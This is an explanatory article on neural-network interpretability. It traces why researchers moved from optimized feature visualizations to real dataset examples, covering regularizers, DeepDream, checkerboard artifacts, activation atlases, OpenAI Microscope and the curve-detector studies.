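# Why interpretability research moved from optimized visualizations to dataset examples

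## Two ways to find out what a unit responds to

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so researchers are left with numbers, often billions of them, that have no labels. A common approach is to pick a single quantity inside the network and find which inputs make it large. If a quantity in an image classifier rises whenever a photograph contains a dog's face and stays low otherwise, a reasonable first guess is that it represents dog faces.

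Researchers find the inputs that a unit responds to most strongly in two ways. They can run the network over a large collection of real images or text and keep the items that produce the highest activations. Or they can construct an input by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activation is as high as they can get it. From about 2015 to 2020, these constructed images were the field's signature tool, and researchers usually printed them beside real ones. Work on language models relies mainly on real text, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) calls searching a dataset the standard approach.

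### Units, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One such function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron for the given input. Convolutional networks, which are built for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and the copies of one neuron across all positions make up a channel. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at each token (a word or a piece of a word).

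A unit is any single quantity of this sort that someone tries to interpret. It may be a neuron, a channel or a direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons have activations z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, a direction is a list of weights v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and its activation is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others. In some parts of a network, individual neurons have no special role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. No operation there singles out any coordinate, so a meaningful direction can point anywhere.

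Another reason to look past neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images constructed to activate the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to some hidden likeness between cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also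 arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

If the useful directions are not the neurons, someone has to find them, and a common tool for that is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes in a layer's activations, written as one vector z, and rebuilds them approximately as

z ≈ b + f₁(z)d₁ + f₂(z)d₂ + …

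Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(z) is a nonnegative number giving the strength of that direction on the current input, and b is a constant. The list of directions, called the dictionary, is usually much longer than the list of neurons. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the sum of the fᵢ, and the second penalty keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. Each entry is an SAE feature and counts as a unit. SAE features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

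### One problem over two sets of inputs

Write a(x) for the activation of a unit on input x. Corpus search takes a dataset D and solves

maximize a(x) over all x in D.

Researchers run the network on every item in the dataset D, record the unit's activations, sort the items by activation, and keep the top ten or so. These items are the unit's dataset examples.

Feature visualization drops the dataset and solves

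maximize a(x) − R(x) over all possible inputs x.

R is the regularizer, a penalty that grows as x becomes less like natural data. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) states the problem in this form. The gradient of a(x) shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the activation. The researcher starts from noise, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the step until the picture settles into an optimized input. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Researchers spent most of a decade studying which R works well for images.

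Feature visualization grew out of corpus search. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) first considered picking out the training or test images that activate a unit most. But it was unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and it was hard to tell by looking at an image which part of it caused the activation. They also noted that this approach "needlessly" restricted the search to existing images, so they searched over all inputs of a fixed length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) instead. They called this procedure activation maximization. Without some limit on length, one could raise the activation of many units indefinitely by increasing the contrast.

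The two problems are also the ends of a single scale. If R is zero for every item in D and infinite for everything else, feature visualization can return only items in D, which makes it corpus search. Without R, any arrangement of pixels is allowed. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) place the methods of their day along this scale. They note that a strong regularizer yields realistic images with more connection to real use, but lets in misleading correlations from the data that a weak one avoids.

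### A worked example

Suppose a unit computes

a = 2s + 0g + 5h,

where s is the amount of ball shape in an image, g is the amount of grass, and h is the amount of a certain fine pattern. The unit responds to balls, ignores grass, and responds very strongly to the pattern. In the dataset every ball lies on grass, ball and grass always come in equal amounts, and the fine pattern never occurs, because no camera produces it. To keep inputs comparable, allow only those of length 1 or less, so that s² + g² + h² is at most 1.

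Corpus search returns the photograph with the most ball in it, which has s = g = 0.71 and h = 0, and an activation of 1.41. The ten highest-activation photographs all show a ball on a lawn. The unit might respond to balls, to grass, or to both equally, since the formulas 2s, 2g and s + g give identical numbers on every image in D. More photographs of the same kind would not help, but a single photograph of a ball on a tiled floor would show which formula is right. An empty lawn would too, but its activation of 0 would put it at the bottom of the list, where a researcher who looks only at the top would never see it.

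Without a penalty, optimization looks for the input of a given length that maximizes 2s + 0g + 5h. That input has (s, g, h) pointing in the same direction as the weights (2, 0, 5). Dividing the weights by their length, √29 or about 5.39, gives (0.37, 0, 0.93). Erhan and colleagues note that the same holds for first-layer units in a real network, where the best input is proportional to the unit's own weights. The activation is 5.39, nearly four times that of the best photograph, and 4.64 of it comes from the fine pattern. The zero for grass correctly shows that the unit ignores grass, which no photograph in D could have shown. But a person looking at the picture sees mostly texture, with a faint ball inside it.

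A penalty of 4 per unit of h lowers h's effective weight from 5 to 1, and the best input becomes (0.89, 0, 0.45). With a penalty of 5 or more, it is (1, 0, 0), a ball with neither pattern nor grass. But regularization can go too far. If the regularizer also penalizes a ball without grass, because the data never contain one, grass reappears in the best input.

| Method | Ball (s) | Grass (g) | Pattern (h) | Activation |
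|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Optimization, no penalty | 0.37 | 0 | 0.93 | 5.39 |
| Optimization, charge of 4 on h | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 | 4.02 |
| Optimization, charge of 5 or more on h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, plus a charge of 1 on any gap between s and g | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |

The unpenalized result describes the unit's arithmetic exactly, because the unit does weight the fine pattern most, but it is misleading about what the unit does while the network sorts photographs, where h is always 0. Getting the clean ball in the fourth row required knowing beforehand which component to suppress. Nobody has that list of components for a real network, so whoever designs R has to guess what counts as unnatural.

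### The same errors in real networks

Corpus search on real text goes wrong in much the way the example suggests. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs in a corpus of questions from the website Quora, but in Wikipedia they opened with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each corpus on its own gave a convincing answer. Across four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, which they attributed partly to each corpus covering only a narrow slice of possible English.

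Photographs have the problem too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much an object's usual surroundings help a classifier detect it. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a simple classifier to detect the object from an image network's activations. They then collected images that the classifier had wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a new classifier with those as its positive examples. The original classifiers reached 81% accuracy on average, and the new ones reached 74% without being trained on any true examples of the object. Guessing would give 50%. Each classifier defines a direction in the network's activations, so a direction labelled "horse" may owe much of its accuracy to whatever tends to surround horses.

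A list of top examples can also be too short to show everything a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays a network's activations live from a webcam, and examined a channel whose nine most activating images all showed dogs' faces. The channel also responded to flowers, which appeared in none of those nine images but were partly visible in the optimized ones. A longer list might have included flowers. Corpus search can yield inputs across the whole range of activations, including weak ones, whereas optimization generally produces one extreme case. The toy example doesn't show this advantage.

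Optimizing images for real networks also produces fine patterns like h. Without a regularizer, optimization tends to produce what Yosinski and colleagues describe as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall structure. *Feature Visualization* likens the resulting images to optical illusions. It reports that the patterns were not fully understood, but traces an important part of them to layers that skip positions as they scan an image, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradients that guide the optimization. Such an image can therefore reflect the network's construction as much as anything the unit has learned.

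The two methods make different errors, so each can check the other, and Olah and colleagues argued for using them together. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the unit's activation, which establishes a causal link. Dataset examples show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else.

### The question

Language-model researchers nevertheless kept using mainly dataset examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, November 2026) still describes scanning a large corpus as the typical way to find the strongest examples, though the best text in a corpus may activate a direction only weakly, or incidentally while being about something else. Why did the field come to rely so heavily on dataset examples, and where would constructed inputs be worth bringing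 back?

Three reasons could explain the move. First, the optimization that works on pixels does not carry over easily to text. Second, researchers may doubt that an optimized input, even a good-looking one, shows how the unit behaves on real data. Third, searching a dataset scales better to many units, since one pass over a corpus finds examples for thousands of them at once, while every optimized input needs its own run. If the first reason explains the move, better optimizers should bring optimized inputs back. If the second does, the doubt would remain unless better optimizers also made the results more trustworthy. The third matters a lot to someone with a million SAE features to describe, but much less to someone who needs to understand a single direction.

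## How optimized images were made readable, 2009 to 2017

### Gradient ascent on small pictures

When Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, they tried it on networks trained without labels on very small images. One dataset held 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and the other held 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. After every gradient step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the real examples, and they stopped when the activation was barely increasing.

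Erhan and colleagues ran gradient ascent from nine random starts for a unit in the third layer and were surprised that most runs produced roughly the same picture. Such a unit depends on the pixels through several nonlinear steps, so each run could easily have ended at a different picture. When they fed each unit's picture back into the network, it mostly activated that unit and few others. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits, and some trained on patches of natural images detected corners.

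At 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to a single best picture. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of larger images. They doubted that a unit in the upper layers of a network for large images would have any simple representation, though they thought convolutional networks might help.

Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and solved

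maximize S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S_c(x) is the network's score for class c, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the number that the network computes just before the softmax, the function that turns 1,000 scores into 1,000 probabilities by dividing e^(S_c) by the sum of all the e^(S_k). Maximizing the probability of "goose" would be a poor substitute, because one can raise it by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes without adding any goose to the picture. Simonyan and colleagues tried it anyway and got unimpressive images. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience but leaves open another explanation, that the softmax simply makes the optimization harder.

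### Regularizers made by hand

Viewers could just make out the classes in the images Simonyan and colleagues produced. Their penalty discourages extreme pixel values but ignores how the pixels are arranged. A fine checkerboard of light and dark pixels gets the same penalty as a picture with one light half and one dark half, because the two have the same length as vectors of pixel values.

A penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels does separate the two. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used one for a related problem, reconstructing a photograph from the activations it had produced in a layer. They reasoned that a network trained to tell classes apart may discard much of the low-level detail of an image, so the researcher has to supply some knowledge of what natural images look like. Their penalty, called total variation,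 is

R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2),

summed over all pixel positions (i, j). The exponent β matters a good deal. Suppose the brightness has to rise by 10 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, one jump of 10 costs 10, and so do ten jumps of 1. With β = 2, the single jump costs 100 and the gradual rise still costs 10. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, while β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

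Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that they applied to the picture after each gradient step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where η is the step size. They tried four such operations. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, and another blurs the picture. The remaining two clear away clutter by setting some pixels to zero, either those with small values or those that contribute little to the activation. To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiplied its value by its gradient and added up the results for the three colours.

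Too much of any one operation could ruin the result, so Yosinski and colleagues generated 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the images, and picked four combinations that complemented one another. The one they considered best on its own was also among the simplest. It multiplied the pixels by 0.9999 at each step, blurred the image every fourth step, and cleared no pixels. From sets of images made with the chosen settings, they could guess an output unit's class in nearly every case.

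### DeepDream

Optimized images reached the general public in June 2015 through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) began with the familiar task of turning noise into a picture of a given class. They reported that this worked only if they also required the picture to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The dumbbells in their images for "dumbbell" always had a muscular arm attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

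They then dropped the choice of a class or unit altogether. Starting from an existing photograph, they picked a layer and amplified whatever it was already responding to. The accompanying code, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximizes the overall length of the layer's list of activations z. In practice it follows the gradient of

½(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²),

whose derivative with respect to each zᵢ is zᵢ itself. A neuron with an activation of 10 therefore counts ten times as much in the next step as a neuron with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud weakly activates neurons for birds, the first step makes the cloud slightly more birdlike, those neurons respond more strongly, and the next step pushes further the same way. After enough steps the sky contains a detailed bird. The network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared everywhere.

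Two weeks after the first post, the three announced in *DeepDream* (2015) that they had released the code. It shifts the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels before each step and divides the gradient by its average size to keep the steps comparable. It works at four scales, starting with a shrunken photograph and enlarging it by a factor of 1.4 each time, so that large shapes form before fine detail. Later methods kept some of these techniques.

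DeepDream gives a sense of how abstract a layer is. Low layers add strokes and simple ornaments to a photograph, and high layers add whole objects. DeepDream is much weaker evidence about any one neuron, because the objective combines all the neurons in the layer and the result depends on the starting photograph. For example, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

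### Where the noise comes from

All of these methods had to suppress the same fine, repetitive patterns. *Feature Visualization* links the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. But the patterns come in large part from how convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with a blank 16 by 16 image, in which every pixel is 1, and a 2 by 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At stride 2 the kernel covers each pixel exactly once, and the −1 always falls on the lower right pixel of a 2 by 2 block.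 The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for that pixel in each block and 1 for the other three. A step of gradient ascent darkens one pixel in four and brightens the rest, creating a regular pattern in the blank image.

Larger kernels also spread gradient unevenly. A kernel three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 falls into two of these windows and pixel 4 into only one, so pixel 3 receives gradient from twice as many windows. In two dimensions, some pixels receive gradient from four times as many windows as others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) studied this uneven overlap in networks that generate images, and pointed out that computing a gradient through a strided convolution is the same operation as the deconvolution in those networks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN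 Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes the extreme case of a 1 by 1 kernel with stride 2, which the classifier ResNet50 contains, where only a quarter of the positions entering the layer receive any gradient from it.

Many networks also shrink images by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. During the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value. This position varies between neighbourhoods, so the gradient forms a less orderly speckle. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the share of fine patterns in a ResNet50's gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, and that the same happened in an untrained network. When they replaced max pooling with averaging, the gradients contained much less fine detail.

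Training may add to the high-frequency noise in optimized images. Yosinski and colleagues found that first-layer neurons for broad edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for neurons that detect the finest edges, probably because natural images contain more broad structure than fine structure. They tentatively suggested that the next layer has to give the fine-edge neurons larger weights for them to have much influence, and that the gradient then carries those larger weights back to the pixels. The untrained network of Muzellec and colleagues shows that this can't be the only cause of the noise.

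### The remedies of 2017

By 2017, nearly every notable paper on optimized images had its own method for suppressing noise. *Feature Visualization* grouped these methods into three types and added a change of coordinates that made the optimization easier.

Frequency penalties are the most direct remedy for noise in optimized images. Any image can be described as a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Total variation explicitly penalizes the fine waves. Blurring the picture after each optimization step has much the same effect, since it amounts to penalizing the squared size of each wave, with a larger penalty at higher frequencies. But sharp edges also contain fine waves, so these methods soften real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving its edges, reduces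 this softening somewhat.

Another family of methods, transformation robustness, looks for images that still activate the unit after small random changes. Before each step, the method slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image. The example from Herdt and colleagues shows why shifting works so well against checkerboards. If the image moves by zero or one pixel in each direction at random, each pixel gets each of the four weights in a quarter of the steps. Every pixel then has the same average gradient, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the pattern cancels out. Herdt and colleagues used this average, over four shifted copies of the gradient, to clean up maps of which pixels matter to a network. A ball is still a ball after moving one pixel to the left or turning by three degrees, so the parts of the gradient that form the ball accumulate.

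Learned priors replace such rules of thumb with a model of real images. One version uses a generator, a network G trained to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The researcher then solves

maximize a(G(z)) over z,

adjusting the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so that the search covers only pictures the generator can make. Another version uses a model that supplies the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images. If the target is a class c, the researcher maximizes log p(x) + log p(c|x). By Bayes' rule this equals log p(x|c) plus a constant, so the procedure favours images that are typical of the class. Learned priors gave the most photorealistic results of any family. But as *Feature Visualization* concedes, it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the prior.

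The change of coordinates works differently, because it leaves the objective as it is. Instead of adjusting pixels, the researcher adjusts the waves that make up the picture, after scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. Write the size of one wave as c = s·u, where s is its typical size in natural images and u is the number that the optimizer adjusts. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is s times the gradient with respect to c. A change in u then changes c by another factor of s, so a step of plain gradient ascent moves the wave by

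Δc = η s² ∂a/∂c.

If a fine wave is typically a tenth the size of a broad one, equal gradients move it only a hundredth as far. Fine detail can still build up, but only where the gradient points toward it consistently over many steps. Colours need similar treatment, since the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured those correlations in the training images and chose new colour coordinates that remove them.

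In principle, the new coordinates shouldn't affect which images are best, only how quickly the optimizer reaches them and which of many local optima it finds. The images looked much better and formed sooner. The article doesn't settle whether the new coordinates merely speed up the search or also act as a hidden regularizer. The optimization kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it had not finished when it was stopped, but the new coordinates also seemed to reduce fine patterns even without any other regularizer.

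Most images in the article combine these coordinates with random transformations. Each took 2,560 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the procedure padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding. The usual target was a whole channel, so the pattern could appear anywhere in the image. The procedure used no generator or other learned model of images.

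### More than one image for each unit

A single readable picture can still be incomplete, because a unit may respond to several quite different things. A classifier's unit for dogs, for example, should respond to a close-up of a face and to a whole dog seen from the side. Earlier researchers had tried to show this variety by clustering the activations of training images and optimizing towards the centre of each cluster, or by starting the optimization from varied real photographs.

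*Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several pictures at once and rewards them for being different. The measure of difference comes from work on artistic style transfer, the repainting of a photograph in the style of a given painting. For each picture, one computes the Gram matrix G of a layer, whose entries are

G_{i,j} = Σ_{x,y} layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j].

Here layer[x, y, i] is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The entry G_{i,j} is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. The diversity term then compares the matrices of all the pictures in pairs:

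C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖),

where a and b now number the pictures and vec(G) is the matrix written out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It is 1 if the two pictures contain the same mixture of patterns and 0 if they have nothing in common. The optimizer maximizes C together with the unit's activation in each picture.

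Because each Gram matrix sums over positions, it measures how strongly channels are active together, regardless of where. Suppose two pictures show the same ball, one on the left and one on the right. If the ball is away from the borders in both, their Gram matrices are nearly identical and the cosine is close to 1. To raise C, the pictures have to differ in texture or shape, not just in position.

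For one channel in the middle of the network, a single optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The diverse set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture instead. Dataset examples, which included a spoon with texture and colour resembling dog fur, broadly confirmed this. Another unit turned out to respond to many kinds of ball. The diversity term also produced images of cats, foxes and cars for unit 4e:55, the polysemantic neuron described earlier.

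Pushing a unit's optimized pictures to differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and may separate the pictures in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the pictures blended different types of ball instead of showing, say, a football in one and a tennis ball in another. Clusters of real photographs divide more naturally.

### What optimization could show that photographs could not

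The article argues for optimization mainly because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." An object with no effect of its own, like the grass in the worked example, has a gradient of zero, so optimization does not push the image toward including it.

The DeepDream dumbbells are a good test of this reasoning. A search for photographs that score highly as "dumbbell" would also have returned arms, but it could not have shown whether the network used the arms or ignored them. The optimized pictures could show this because the prior that Mordvintsev and colleagues describe concerned only simple statistics, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and contained nothing about arms. The arms must have come from the classifier, and they appeared because they raised the score. Optimization therefore showed that arms, which were correlated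 with dumbbells in the data, had a causal effect inside the network.

The other advantage is flexibility. Corpus search can only rank the images that happen to exist, while an optimizer can pursue any number that one can compute from an image and differentiate. To see how two units interact, one can maximize a weighted sum of their activations,

(1 − t)a₁ + t a₂,

and watch the picture change as t goes from 0 to 1. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. One can also ask how a given picture would have to change for an additional unit to become active, or follow a unit's preferred image as the network trains. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a later survey, similarly lists control over the content of the images as a benefit for experiments. None of this tells a researcher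 which combinations of units are worth looking at. Random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons, and the article admits to having "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful ones.

*Feature Visualization* also describes what photographs do better. They cover the whole range of activations, while optimization can show only the highest and, with a second picture, the lowest. Photographs are varied without a diversity term added to the objective. For example, nobody would have thought to construct the spoon, and it supported reading that unit as a fur-texture detector better than another picture of a dog would have.

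The article ranks regularizers from weakest to strongest, on a scale between free optimization and corpus search: frequency penalties, transformation robustness, learned priors, and dataset examples. A frequency penalty excludes fine patterns but has no term for which objects appear together, so a ball on a bare background can receive as low a penalty as a ball on grass. A generator trained on photographs of balls on lawns would probably add the lawn. The causal argument therefore weakens as the prior gets stronger. The article's final combination of transformations and rescaled waves is far from the strong end of the scale, which is one reason its pictures look strange.

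Researchers also chose a point on this scale partly by taste. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that they kept changes to the procedure that made the pictures more intelligible to them. It compares this with exploratory data analysis, which is useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. If a method has been tuned until its pictures make sense, sensible pictures are poor evidence that the units are easy to understand. The essay adds that nobody had conclusively shown that the fine patterns were irrelevant to real photographs.

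Muzellec and colleagues later found some evidence that much of the fine detail in the gradient is unnecessary. After they removed it, the gradient still predicted the network's response to small changes in an image almost as well as before. That supports cleaning up the gradient, but it does not show that a particular cleaned-up picture describes its unit correctly. From 2020, researchers tested the causal argument more directly by asking whether people who had seen optimized images could predict what a unit would respond to.

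## Optimized images as standard evidence, 2018 to 2021

*Feature Visualization* described how to make readable optimized images, and Google soon put the code into a free library called Lucid. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced the library and used the images in a new way, as labels within a longer explanation of how a network reaches a decision. In one example, a network detects a floppy ear in a photograph, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". The optimized image identifies the ear, and a separate calculation measures the detection's effect on the answer.

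### Activation atlases

*Feature Visualization* had left open which combinations of neurons were worth looking at. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) chose the combinations of activations that real photographs produce in a layer, because those are the ones the network uses.

"Activation Atlas" (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, it recorded the activations of every channel in one layer at a single random position away from the edges. This gave a million vectors of up to 512 numbers each. The UMAP algorithm then arranged the vectors on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together where it could. Finally, the paper divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and optimized an image to match each average.

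Let v be the average vector for a cell and h the activations that a candidate image produces. The simplest objective is the dot product h · v, but an image can score well on it by producing very large activations that point in roughly the right direction. Carter and colleagues therefore used

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose v has length 1. An image whose h has length 10 and lies 60 degrees away from v has a dot product of 5. Another, whose h has length 4 and points exactly along v, has a dot product of only 4. With n = 1, the first score falls to 2.5 and the second stays at 4, so the better match wins.

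Each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports. Carter and colleagues found this class by multiplying each neuron's activation by the rate at which that neuron raises a class score, adding up the products, and averaging the totals over the cell.

In a middle layer, the atlas shows animal heads in one corner, with fur below them, then legs standing on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and open water. People have a separate region, although very few ImageNet classes are people. The labels there are for things people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "hammer". Sand and water occupy separate cells in this layer, both supporting the class "sandbar", and a later layer merges them into one.

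The most useful atlases compared two classes. In the comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", the cells that supported "wok" included something that looked like noodles. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic object supported "scuba diver", though it supported "steam locomotive" most of all. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks, a connection that was clear from the picture but would have been baffling from the label alone. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one pattern resembled a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball.

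Carter and colleagues tested predictions from these readings by pasting small pictures onto photographs. A baseball in the corner of a grey whale photograph changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The network switched to the predicted class on about two in five photographs, and on about half when the patch had the most effective size and corner. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures weren't working simply by covering something up. OpenAI, which had collaborated with Google on the atlases, reported in its announcement a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for other patches.

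Carter and colleagues chose these comparisons by hand and tested a single network. They also note that patches optimized to fool a network work far more reliably. Still, a person had looked at an optimized image, guessed what the network would do with a real photograph, and often been right. The noodles are like the grass in the worked example, except that the class scores and pasted patches showed that this network does use them. People used the optimized image to decide what to paste.

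An atlas is also partly a corpus search, because it can show only combinations of activations that the sampled photographs produce. A sample of 100,000 vectors was often enough, but averaging within the cells of a poorly chosen grid could hide an important pattern. Computing an atlas took from several minutes to several hours.

### OpenAI Microscope

Atlases gave an overview of a layer. In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website for looking at individual units. It had pictures for every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine well-known vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Every unit had its own link. If a researcher claimed that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b, anyone could open the pages for all three units and judge the claim.

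OpenAI gave speed as one reason for building Microscope. Lucid was already free, but using it to make the pictures for a neuron took minutes, while opening a Microscope page took seconds. OpenAI credits that difference with helping its researchers find unexpected units, such as detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Another reason was that visualizing networks systematically could take hundreds of GPU hours, and OpenAI could do that work once for everyone. OpenAI also hoped to provide "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparison, according to text from the site quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* (2020).

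Microscope displayed dataset examples as well as optimized images, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for that reason. Researchers at the time commonly worked with both. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), Chris Olah begins with photographs that activate unit 4b:409, all showing dogs' heads. The unit might be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah then turns to the optimized image, which has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, and concludes that the unit needs the combination to activate.

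In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the network's first 1,056 neurons into families and represented each neuron by its optimized image. They compare the image to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number, and say that it isn't meant to capture everything the neuron does. To decide what a neuron did, they also looked at dataset examples and weights. Optimized images may therefore have been more prominent in the published figures than in the reasoning behind them.

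Lucid is no longer maintained. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists Lucid's repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Lucid never moved to version 2 of TensorFlow, the framework it runs on, according to the developer of *Luna*, a package written to fill that gap. *Lucent* adapts Lucid's code to PyTorch, another framework. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but that doesn't show that the collection itself still works. An independent viewer for InceptionV1, by the developer akankshanc, shows each neuron's optimized image with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

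### The curve detectors

Olah and colleagues started the Circuits project in 2020 to work out, neuron by neuron, how InceptionV1 computes its answers. Its most thorough study of individual neurons, *Curve Detectors*, examines about ten in layer 3b that respond to curved lines at different angles. Cammarata and colleagues expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Many researchers doubted that neurons had describable meanings, and curves made a good test case because they are simple enough that a neuron's response to them can be checked in several independent ways.

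Optimization produced a curve every time, even when the researchers added a diversity term to make the images differ from one another. They took this as evidence that curves cause the response and that no very different kind of image causes it equally well. But they saw that a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation.

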